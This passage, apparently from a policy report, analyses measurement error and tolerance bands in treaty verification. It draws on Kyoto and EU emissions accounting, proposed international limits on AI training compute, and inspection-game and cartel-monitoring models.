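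Three features made such a strict rule tolerable. The limit applied to five years together, which averaged out some of the random error. A country could also buy emission units from others, and it could keep buying them for 100 days after the final review was due to end. An honest government that was slightly over the limit, perhaps only because of an error in its inventory, could therefore buy enough units to comply without facing any accusation.

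The third was a fixed penalty, under which the committee would deduct 1.3 times any remaining excess from the country's allowance for the next period. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in the base year and had to cut by 8 percent, which gave it 460 units for the five years. If it reported 465 and bought nothing, it would lose 6.5 units from its next allowance. The excess is about 1 percent, well within the error of any inventory in the first table, but the penalty is the same whether or not the country overran on purpose. The country also had to submit a plan for getting back on course, and it could not sell units until the committee was satisfied.

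A penalty proportional to the excess is less sensitive to measurement error than a finding of guilt. If the inventory was wrong by one unit, the penalty was wrong by only 1.3 units, whereas under the nuclear test limit a small error in a seismic reading could lead to an accusation of cheating. A government considering a deliberate overrun would also know that it had to give up 1.3 units for each unit of excess.

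Because the penalty applied in the next period, a country could avoid it by leaving the system. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The 2015 Paris Agreement, now the main climate treaty, lets countries set their own targets and has no comparable deduction. They must still report inventories, but an error in one no longer determines whether a government incurs a penalty.

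### When the baseline changes

Officials recalculate inventories for past years when they find a better method. When a limit is set as a percentage of a base year's emissions, this creates the same baseline problem as the missile rule in SALT II.

The Kyoto parties dealt with this problem by turning the percentage into a fixed number of tonnes. Reviewers examined the base year once, at the start, and the result determined the country's allowance. If they adjusted a base-year estimate, the government could not replace it later, but it could replace an adjusted estimate for a year within the commitment period. It had to submit the revised estimate no later than its inventory for 2012, and the reviewers had to accept it.

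Fixing the allowance gave everyone a known limit, but it also meant that later emissions could be calculated with different emission factors from those used for the base year. Suppose that 20 of a country's 100 base-year units were nitrous oxide, and that it cut every gas by 8 percent, to a total of 92. Scientists then find that the emission factor for nitrous oxide should have been 30 percent higher. Recalculated, the later total is 97.5 units. If the base year stays at 100, the country appears to have cut emissions by only 2.5 percent and misses its target. If officials recalculate the base year too, it becomes 106, and the cut is again 8 percent.

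The fixed allowance removes some of the benefit of correlated errors. A shared bias cancels out while the method stays the same, but if the method improves for the later years only, the whole bias shows up as an apparent increase. A government in this position has a reason to keep using a method it knows to be wrong. Recalculating the limit whenever the method changes would be fairer to honest governments but would let others look for revisions that raise their allowance.

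The choice of baseline could matter more than any error in measuring it. Denmark's emissions in 2001 were 0.2 percent below 1990 according to its ordinary inventory, but 10.7 percent below after the government corrected the 1990 figure for electricity trade and unusual temperatures. Denmark used the corrected figure to track progress toward its national target, while the EU used the uncorrected one in its total. Several formerly communist countries had base years in the late 1980s, before their industries collapsed, which gave them larger allowances than 1990 would have.

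### Tighter tolerances for larger emitters

The EU Emissions Trading System applies to individual power stations and factories, where measurement is much easier than for a whole country. Its rules require more accurate measurement at sites that emit more. The permitted uncertainty in the amount of fuel burnt ranges from 7.5 percent at the lowest of four levels to 1.5 percent at the highest. Sites emitting more than 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year normally have to meet the highest level, while smaller sites can use a lower one. An operator can get permission to use a lower level if the required one is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

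A percentage tolerance that falls as sites get larger keeps the absolute errors closer together. At 7.5 percent, a site that burns enough fuel to emit 40,000 tonnes could be wrong by 3,000 tonnes, and one that emits 2 million tonnes could be wrong by 150,000. A tolerance of 1.5 percent would reduce the larger site's possible error to 30,000 tonnes. Large operators can also more easily afford the better meters needed to meet it.

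An independent auditor then checks each site's annual report. If mistakes exceed 5 percent of the reported total, or 2 percent for sites emitting more than 500,000 tonnes, the auditor normally treats them as material, meaning they must be corrected before the report can pass. This audit tolerance does not entitle the operator to emit more. Operators must also correct any smaller mistakes the auditor finds, and must hand over an allowance for every tonne they report. As under the Kyoto Protocol, the tolerance applies to the accuracy of measurement, and the limit is compared with the unadjusted reported figure.

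### Checking against the atmosphere

Reviewers and auditors can confirm that a party followed the method, but not that the method gives the right answer. If every government uses the same standard emission factor and it is 30 percent too low, reviewers will find no discrepancy. The obvious independent check is to measure the gases in the air and work backwards to their sources.

In 2004 Jonas and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify compliance with the Kyoto limits in the strict sense. Carbon dioxide measured over a country includes gas from neighbouring countries and from forests and soils, and the protocol counted only some of the land. Instruments cannot distinguish counted gas from uncounted gas unless it carries a chemical fingerprint of its source. Jonas and colleagues also criticised the IPCC for listing comparison with another organisation's estimates as a form of verification,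 alongside atmospheric measurements, because two calculated estimates can share the same mistake.

Refrigerant gases are easier to check against atmospheric measurements because they have no natural sources, and Britain publishes atmospheric estimates of them alongside its inventory. But for most of a country's emissions, the treaty relied on figures calculated by agreed methods, and no outside measurement could confirm those figures to within the few percent that governments had promised to cut.

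## Margins in proposed international limits on AI training

Governments have not agreed on an international limit on AI training, but researchers have drafted several. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a set amount of training compute. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. A measurement error of 30 percent would matter once a threshold was in force and a developer was close to it, but it is small compared with that range, which may explain why drafters have paid so little attention to measurement error.

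According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

### Three thresholds and no tolerance band

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training:

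| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No declaration or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declared in advance, approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and open to monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft has no tolerance band or breach allowance. Scher and colleagues chose to limit operations because these are "relatively easy to define and measure". The institute is more cautious in a companion piece, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which lists unresolved ambiguities in counting FLOP among the drawbacks of such limits.

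Some of those ambiguities are in the draft itself. It counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a 32-bit one presumably counts as two. Read literally, "operations done" also includes recomputed activations, which the EU leaves out. A run of 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the EU's method would reach 10²⁴ under the draft if the developer repeated every forward pass. The definition also leaves unclear whether several training runs on the same model count together.

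The draft does contain a different kind of slack. It sets the ban below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. It does not class models of that size as dangerous. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore probably do no harm, but an inspector who found one would still have to treat it as a breach.

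The draft mostly counts inspectors' doubt against the party. If they cannot get "sufficient assurance" about what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off. Metrologists would call this guarded acceptance. The draft gives no figure for how much assurance is sufficient. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated a declared run as approved if the inspecting agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The current draft instead lets either inspector stop a run by withholding approval.

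The draft treats unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Other countries may respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, so a mistaken finding could lead to an attack. An approved run that accidentally exceeded the limits might escape this presumption because inspectors had authorised it. The presumption would still apply to undeclared runs, which outsiders can measure least accurately.

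### How a monitored zone absorbs errors

Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the rules are the same for every new model. If a developer estimates a run at 10²³ FLOP and is wrong by up to 30 percent, the true figure is between 7 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²³. The developer has to declare the run anywhere in that range, and the run is far below the level at which training is banned. Even an error of a factor of two would not change which rules apply.

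The same 30 percent error could take a run planned at 9 × 10²³ to 1.17 × 10²⁴, which is illegal. To be sure of staying under the ban, the developer would have to plan for no more than 7.7 × 10²³. The range between that figure and the ban is only about 6 percent of the monitored zone on a logarithmic scale, but runs will cluster near the ban. Many developers will want the largest model they can legally train, just as American weapons designers planned tests at 150 kilotons.

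The problem near the ban is easier to manage because inspectors at the site have the training code and data. They can calculate the operations as the developer does, without relying on a power meter, and the developer can stop if the count approaches 10²⁴. A guard band also sacrifices little performance, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, small differences in training compute tend to produce small differences in performance. A developer would likewise gain little from a small deliberate overrun.

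If a party discovers that a run has already passed a threshold, it must report and halt the run, and needs approval to resume. This lets an honest developer correct a mistake during training. The article on training has no rule for a finished model whose total turns out to have been 1.1 × 10²⁴.

An error at the lower threshold is less serious. A developer that miscounts and fails to declare a run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP has broken the rules, but the ban starts at more than 80 times that amount. For models that existed before the agreement, the monitored zone is narrower, because the ban on further training starts at 10²³ FLOP, ten times the lower threshold.

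### An earlier draft and its 32-bit operations

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP and a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The range between these thresholds spans a factor of 1,000, but the paper includes no tolerance band.

The proposal defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers do much of their training in shorter formats. Under a literal reading, 16-bit and 8-bit operations would not count at all. If negotiators converted them according to the number of bits, an 8-bit operation would count as a quarter of a FLOP, and a developer could perform 4 × 10²⁴ of them before reaching the ban. Under the institute's counting rule, the same run would be four times the limit. No plausible tolerance band would cover a difference of that size, so drafters need to settle the unit before setting a tolerance.

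Miotti's ban also covers possessing and using a model above the threshold. If someone recalculated an old training run and got a figure just over 10²⁴, everyone with a copy of the model would be in breach. One clause anticipates a small overrun. It would require governments to prepare plans to stop a run before, or "immediately after", it crosses the threshold, but it doesn't specify how far past the threshold the run may get.

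Scholefield and colleagues describe another proposal with three levels, in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each additional threshold is another point where a small error changes a developer's duties, but the change at each threshold can be smaller than a jump from no rules to a complete ban.

### Sixteen chips for two years

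The institute's draft requires governments to register any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters have to be in declared facilities, where the coalition's technical body coordinates monitoring by the parties. Smaller clusters are exempt.

The institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The arithmetic is right, on favourable assumptions about speed. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a 16-bit format, so 16 of them perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. If they ran at peak speed throughout, 10²⁴ operations would take 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 731 days. The draft gets the same result by assuming an 8-bit format, which is twice as fast, and 50 percent utilisation.

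A less efficient operator, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, would need five years on the same cluster. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at full peak speed, the work would take one year. The exemption therefore leaves a comfortable margin for a single cluster, at least at the start of an agreement.

The margin at the lower threshold is much smaller. Under the draft's assumptions, an exempt cluster passes 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. The owner's government must then report the run, but no inspector monitors the chips, so compliance depends largely on the owner's honesty.

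The larger problem is that the exemption applies to each cluster separately. A hundred exempt clusters contain 1,600 chips, and if they worked together with no loss of efficiency, they would pass 10²⁴ in about a week. The draft forbids this by counting chips networked to work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are, and by barring parties from splitting up a cluster to avoid registration. But inspectors have no register of the small clusters, and governments only have to make "reasonable efforts" to track chip sales and notice when someone is assembling a larger cluster.

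Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about undetected chips in general, which can break an agreement if their combined computing power exceeds the threshold. They estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. One million chips would be enough for 62,500 clusters of exempt size.

Limiting the total number of exempt chips in each country would not preserve the two-year margin, because even 1,000 exempt H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days if they worked together efficiently. The exemption is safe only while scattered clusters are hard to combine or combining them is easy to detect.

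Lowering the exemption from 16 H100s would not help much either. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and the institute admits that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. A lower limit would also affect more ordinary users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates the computing power of 16 H100s with that of about 48 high-end gaming cards, so the limit of eight H100s that Scher and colleagues consider would correspond to about 24 cards.

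### When less computing is enough

Better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given capability. The institute cites an estimate that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level every year, and says that recent data suggest a faster decline. A fixed number of FLOP therefore allows more capability over time, and so does a tolerance band expressed in FLOP.

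Suppose an agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a tolerance band of 30 percent (3 × 10²³ FLOP). If the yearly threefold improvement continued, it would have the following effects.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ model from the start | Value of the 3 × 10²³ band in FLOP at the start | Time for 16 H100s to train the matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 730 days |
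| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 243 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9 days |

After about 13 months, the computing allowed by the tolerance band alone would be enough to train a model as capable as the whole limit allowed at the start. After a little over four years, a developer could train the equivalent of a banned model with less than 10²² FLOP, without declaring it.

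The institute's draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms and allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs. If these restrictions held improvement to 20 percent a year, the hundredfold zone would last about 25 years. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump would shrink a hundredfold zone to about fourteenfold. The agreement would also take time to negotiate. If it entered into force two years after the drafters chose the numbers, a threefold yearly improvement would have made the ban nine times looser than intended.

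The obvious response is to lower the thresholds. The head of the institute's proposed technical body could change them immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Miotti proposes reviewing them at least once a year. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months.

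A tolerance band set as a percentage of the limit would shrink as the limit fell, but the verifier's errors would not. For example, 10²³ unexplained operations at a data centre would be 10% of a limit of 10²⁴ and 100% of a limit of 10²³. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits fall, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

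*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a small share of the world's AI computing could fall within the margin of error, especially when the verifier relies on power meters. If the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted were all as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 10²⁴ operations every two minutes. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, an error of 1 percent in a year's worldwide total could therefore hide about 2,500 forbidden runs. The verifier could never enforce such a limit through worldwide accounts and would have to check what individual groups of chips were doing.

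### Daley's declaration threshold

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size before it began. These larger runs would be legal as long as the other side could monitor them. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, presents the agreement as a test case and does not specify a threshold or a margin of error.

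Measurement error does less damage under such a rule, because a developer that is unsure whether its run will cross the threshold can declare it without giving up any computing. But monitoring reveals secrets, such as how quickly a country can assemble chips and how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government that worries about espionage would want to declare as little as possible, so an error of a few percent near the threshold would still matter to it.

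Daley argues that technical evidence alone cannot determine how much verification is adequate. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept and did not come from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

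The two governments would face similar choices about compute. They would have to decide how large an undeclared run the verifier must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. They would also need a rule for adding up the parts of a run spread over several sites. An engineer can calculate whether a set of instruments would have a 90% chance of detecting a run of three times the threshold within a week, but governments have to decide whether that is good enough.

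Daley accepts that detection limits and false alarm rates still narrow the choice of reasonable standards. But opponents of an agreement can pick the most pessimistic technical assumption and present it as the only responsible one. During the test ban debate, they did this with the possibility of muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. For compute, an opponent could quote the theoretical maximum that a power meter might miss, which is almost three times the largest amount that researchers concealed in a test.

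Demands for certainty can also be self-defeating. When a government that fears espionage restricts access, uncertainty grows, and its rivals cite that uncertainty as a reason to demand more access. Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, and publish the ranges of uncertainty. The precedent is a group of seismologists who spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the worldwide nuclear test ban treaty. AI would require much shorter testing cycles.

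### Graded responses to doubtful evidence

Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, with milder ones such as extra inspections coming before harsher ones such as loss of market access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar sequence for inconclusive evidence, from requests for clarification to partial penalties.

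Requests for clarification would preferably go through a permanent commission of experts. When investigating a site, the verifier could check a larger random sample of the work done there, much as the IAEA does when it makes a nuclear plant remeasure its whole stock. These investigations are expensive and disruptive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

The next step is to reveal more information. A compliance check would normally give the verifier only a yes or a no, to protect trade secrets. The parties could agree to let the check report more, or allow more people to examine the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own staff and, if necessary, eventually letting foreign inspectors read the code. Switching off the party's chips in an emergency would rule out a continuing violation at the declared sites, but it would have a high economic cost and provide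 no information about hidden sites.

Partial penalties are meant to deter creeping violations, in which a party commits a series of doubtful breaches without being punished for any of them. For each doubtful breach, the enforcing governments would impose part of the normal penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. However, this would sometimes penalize honest parties too.

In the earlier example of ten parties with monthly readings, nine are exactly at the limit of 100, one is at 110, and the alarm level is 116.5. About 37 percent of alarms fall on the party over the limit. If the penalty for a proven breach is 100 points, a penalty in proportion to the evidence would be 37 points for each alarm. The party at 110 would receive about 114 points a year on average, and each honest party at the limit about 22. A party that stayed at 90 would receive less than 2. The penalty would discourage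 the overrun, but it would also push honest parties to keep a guard band.

Under the institute's draft, a party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's Executive Council then finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the party give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The draft does not tie these steps to the size of the overrun or the strength of the evidence.

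The council would initially consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so each could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. But the clause on protective action lets a country act without the council's prior approval if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. In a dispute between the two, the accused government could therefore veto milder responses but could not veto protective action, which includes the most dangerous ones.

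## How wide a tolerance band should be

How wide a tolerance band should be depends on the accuracy of the instruments, the harm a false alarm or a missed breach would do, and how a party acts once it knows the alarm level. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) traces the use of game theory on such problems to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections.

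### What the two mistakes cost

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, gives a rule for when a government should accuse its treaty partner. If P is the probability of a breach, given the evidence and everything else the government knows, the rule simplifies to accusing when

P × (cost of a missed breach) > (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a false alarm and a missed breach are equally harmful, the government should accuse when it thinks a breach is more likely than not. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful, it should wait until it is 90 percent sure.

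In the example with a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, suppose that the party is either exactly at the limit or at 110. The alarm level with the lowest expected cost is then

A = 105 + 10 × ln((1 − p) / p × F / M),

where p is the probability of a breach before the reading, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed breach. If p is 10 percent and the costs are equal, the alarm level is 127. It falls to 104 if a missed breach costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and rises to 150 if a false alarm costs ten times as much as a missed breach. Two governments could therefore trust the same meter and still want alarm levels 46 units apart.

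Close to a compute limit, a false alarm probably does more harm than a missed breach, because a model trained with 10 percent too much computing is hardly more capable than a legal one. A twofold overrun would matter more, but the verifier would detect it more easily.

Governments have sometimes considered only missed violations and ignored false alarms. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that intelligence agencies rated verification by the chance of detecting a violation, and counted 90 percent or more as "high confidence". O'Neill objects that a verifier could get a perfect score by calling every reading a breach.

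The formula for A treats p as fixed, but a party that learns the alarm level is 150 may become more willing to run at 110.

### How a known band changes behaviour

A party that gains from every extra unit of computing, and treats an accusation only as a penalty to weigh against that gain, will keep adding units until the next one would raise its expected penalty by more than the unit is worth. Suppose the party would give up 100 units of computing to avoid the penalty. With an alarm level of 116.5 units and a standard deviation of 10, one more unit at the limit of 100 raises the chance of an alarm by about one percentage point. This raises the expected penalty by about one unit, so the party stops at about 100. If it would give up only 50 units to avoid the penalty, it goes up to about 105.

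The table shows what happens when the instruments improve and the penalty stays at 100 units.

| Standard deviation of a reading | Party's best level if the alarm level stays at 116.5 | Alarm level that keeps false alarms at 5% | Party's best level with that alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 116.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 106 | 108.2 | 98 |
| 2 | 112 | 103.3 | 98 |
| 1 | 114 | 101.6 | 99 |

If the band stays the same while the measurement error shrinks, a party can exceed the stated limit by most of the band with little risk of being measured above it, and the top of the band effectively becomes the limit. Drafters can prevent this by tying the band to the current measurement error instead of writing a permanent percentage into the agreement.

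The penalty also has to be large enough to give the party a reason to stop. With a standard deviation of 10, a penalty worth less than about 25 units never outweighs the gain from the next unit. The penalty must also grow with the overrun. If it stayed at 100 units whatever the excess, a party able to reach 200 would do better to do so and accept the penalty.

Not every party calculates this way. Some governments would value a reputation for compliance, and a developer unsure of its own count would stay lower. The historical evidence is also indirect, because neither the weapons designers under the nuclear test limit nor Iran had a published band to aim for.

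A verifier could keep the alarm level secret to make it harder to exploit. But honest parties would then not know how large a guard band they needed. The Soviet Union had this problem when the United States kept its seismic formula secret.

### When announcing the test helps

Avenhaus begins with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger who cares only about money will pay when the chance of inspection is above 5 percent. If everyone paid, the company would save money by cutting inspections, and some passengers would then stop paying. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, some passengers always travel without a ticket.

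An arms control inspector faces the same problem, with the added complication of false alarms. Let d be a party's gain from an undetected breach, b its loss if the inspector catches it, and f its loss from a false accusation. If P is the chance of detecting a breach and α is the chance of a false alarm, the party complies when

P × b − (1 − P) × d > α × f.

Suppose first that the inspector has one fixed test and can only choose whether to use it. If the party always complied, every alarm would be false, and the inspector would do better to stop using the test. The party would then have a reason to cheat, so in equilibrium it cheats some of the time.

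The outcome changes if the inspector can announce a false alarm rate and be bound by it. The inspector then picks the lowest rate at which complying is at least as good for the party as cheating, and the party complies. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership because the inspector moves first.

The announcement works only if the party believes it. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, applies a similar model to nuclear test limits and points out that once an inspector has induced compliance, any alarm would be false, so the inspector would prefer to accept every reading. A compute verifier would face the same temptation whenever an accusation was politically inconvenient. The parties could reduce this temptation by writing the test into the agreement and making the first follow-up automatic.

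Weissenberger's model also shows why the theoretical optimum is risky. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms, so the inspector does best with the highest level that still deters cheating. Just above that level, the inspected party switches from complying to cheating. An inspector who slightly overestimates how much that party fears being caught could set the level too high and lose the whole benefit, so it makes sense to set it somewhat below the optimum.

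Announcing a test does not change the behavior of a party that would comply anyway, or of one that no penalty would deter. Weissenberger assigns a probability to each of these types. If the other party is very likely to comply regardless, the inspector should accept more missed breaches to avoid false alarms, and in extreme cases should not verify at all. If the other party is very likely to cheat regardless, it may be better to have no treaty.

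Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe researchers who think states generally comply well with agreements even with little enforcement. If those agreements mostly required governments to do what they had already planned, that record of compliance would be weak evidence that states would comply with a compute limit.

### A year's compute budget

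Suppose a party may use 1,200 units of computing a year, or 100 a month. The verifier's monthly readings have a standard deviation of 10 units, and the party uses 110 units every month. By the end of the year, it has exceeded its budget by 120 units.

If the errors are independent, the year's total has a standard deviation of 34.6 units (10 × √12), and an alarm level of 1,257 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. With the party's true total at 1,320, this yearly test detects the excess about 97 percent of the time. Separate monthly tests with the same yearly false alarm rate would detect it only about 47 percent of the time.

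Now suppose that half the variance is systematic. Each month's variance of 100 consists of 50 that is random and 50 that comes from the same bias all year. The variance of the total is

12 × 50 + 12² × 50 = 7,800,

because a shared error grows with the number of months, while the standard deviation of the random part grows only with its square root. The standard deviation is now 88.3 units and the alarm level 1,345, which is above the party's true total. The test catches the party only about 39 percent of the time.

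The table's last column uses Avenhaus's condition and assumes that a false accusation harms the party as much as the overrun would benefit it.

| Systematic share of the variance | Alarm level for the year | Chance of catching the overrun | Loss from being caught needed to deter it, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,257 | 97% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 1,283 | 77% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 1,310 | 56% | 0.88 |
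| 50% | 1,345 | 39% | 1.7 |
| All | 1,397 | 26% | 3.0 |

A detection rate of 39 percent is enough to deter the overrun if the penalty for being caught is 1.7 times what the party would gain. Such a penalty seems feasible for a small overrun.

Waiting longer reduces only the random part of the measurement error. If the errors were independent, a test on two years of readings would catch the overrun more than 99.9 percent of the time. If half the variance were systematic, a second year of readings would raise the chance of detection only from 39 to 40 percent, and it could never exceed 41 percent however long the verifier waited. Better calibration would help much more. Halving the systematic error would raise the one-year detection rate to 79 percent, while halving the random error would raise it only to 40 percent.

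A verifier that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would set the alarm level at 1,257. If half the variance were systematic, an honest party exactly at its limit would have a 26 percent chance of triggering an alarm. Compute verifiers could easily make this mistake, since an error in the assumed energy per operation or in the utilisation affects every month's reading.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study when a verifier should wait for the total of all readings. If the timing of detection doesn't matter, the verifier can wait until the last reading to raise an alarm, and only the overall chances of a false alarm and a missed breach count. The verifier should assume that the party knows the test and will spread its overrun in whatever way is hardest to detect. Among tests with the same false alarm rate, the best is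 the one least likely to miss an overrun spread that way.

If early detection matters, tests are instead compared by the average time they take to raise an alarm when the party complies and when it cheats. A compute verifier would usually care about timing, because a party could put its whole overrun into one month and finish training a forbidden model long before the year ended.

The verifier can run both tests and divide the 5 percent false alarm rate between them. If errors are independent, the yearly test would still detect the steady overrun 93 percent of the time. The monthly alarm level would be about 129, and a single month at 150 would trigger the alarm 98 percent of the time.

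A party can also cheat on a yearly test if it sees the readings as they come in. A party that has complied for nine months and used 900 units has about a 9 percent chance of a measured total of 860 or less. If it sees 860, it can use 120 units a month for the last three months with only about a 2 percent chance of an alarm. The verifier can prevent this by withholding the readings until the end of the year.

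Quick reporting is not always an advantage. With perfect monitoring, a shorter reporting delay has the same effect on cooperation as a lower interest rate, which makes future benefits worth more. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish between the two effects when monitoring is imperfect.

### Retaliation when nobody cheated

Inspection games assume an inspector who can reliably punish, but two rival governments might have only their own estimates of each other's computing and the threat to stop complying. Economists have studied this situation in cartels, where firms agree to restrict production to keep prices high but cannot see each other's output.

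Green and Porter (1984) analyse such a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls if another firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and each produces its restricted share while the market price stays above it. If the price drops below the trigger, all the firms compete normally for a fixed number of periods, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to restricted production.

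A firm that overproduces earns more now but increases the chance of a price war. The agreement holds if, at the agreed output, the gain from producing slightly more exactly equals the expected loss from that added risk. The value of membership to a firm is

V = c / (1 − β) + (m − c) / (1 − β + (β − β^T) × F),

where m is its profit in a cooperative period and c its profit in a competitive one. F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a cooperative period, β is how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's, and a price war lasts T − 1 periods. The first term is what the firm would earn without a cartel, and the second is its gain from cooperating. If F is 5 percent and price wars last three months, the cartel spends about 13 percent of its time in price wars, even if every firm always keeps to the agreement.

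In the model, no firm cheats, because the trigger makes cheating unprofitable. The firms can work this out, so they know a low price must be due to weak demand. They retaliate anyway, because if they ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without consequences and the agreement would collapse.

The firms also give up some profit by producing somewhat more than a monopoly would, which weakens the temptation to cheat and makes price wars shorter or less frequent. Similarly, two governments with poor information about each other might only be able to sustain a looser compute limit than both would prefer.

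The price reflects only total production, so a cartel of this kind cannot tell which member cheated. A compute verifier usually measures each party separately, so it can penalise the responsible party alone. But if the only penalty is to abandon the agreement, a false alarm harms every party, as it does in the cartel.

In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best possible rule of this type. They found that firms need only two production levels and a division of prices into two regions for each level. After each period, the firms switch to either the best or the worst arrangement they can sustain. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) extends this "bang-bang" result to a wider class of games.

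According to a summary by Pearce, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), milder punishment is usually less efficient. It has to be imposed in response to more signals to deter cheating equally well, and the additional signals are worse for distinguishing cheating from bad luck. In the compute example, suppose a party gains 10 units by running at 110 instead of 100, and the penalty is just large enough to cancel this gain.

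| Alarm level | Chance of an alarm at 100 | Chance of an alarm at 110 | Penalty needed | Average cost to an honest party per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 16% | 50% | 29 | 4.6 |
| 116.5 | 5% | 26% | 48 | 2.4 |
| 126 | 0.5% | 5% | 199 | 0.9 |
| 130 | 0.1% | 2% | 467 | 0.6 |

On these assumptions, a wide tolerance band with a harsh penalty is best for honest parties. This result is a poor guide for an arms agreement, because few governments would believe a threat to impose a penalty 47 times as large as the gain. It also depends on knowing how often extreme errors occur. If the meter read 10 units too high, an honest party's loss would rise from 0.6 to 11 units per reading with an alarm level of 130, but by a smaller proportion, from 4.6 to 15, with a level of 110. Milder penalties are therefore safer when the verifier may have missed a bias.

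Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in arms races. Downs, Rocke and Siverson list imperfect intelligence among the obstacles to restraint in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, along with deliberate deception and problems of interpretation and control. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated states that try to influence each other through actions instead of formal negotiations. One strategy matched the rival's last change in armaments, while a more cautious strategy answered a conciliatory step with a smaller one.

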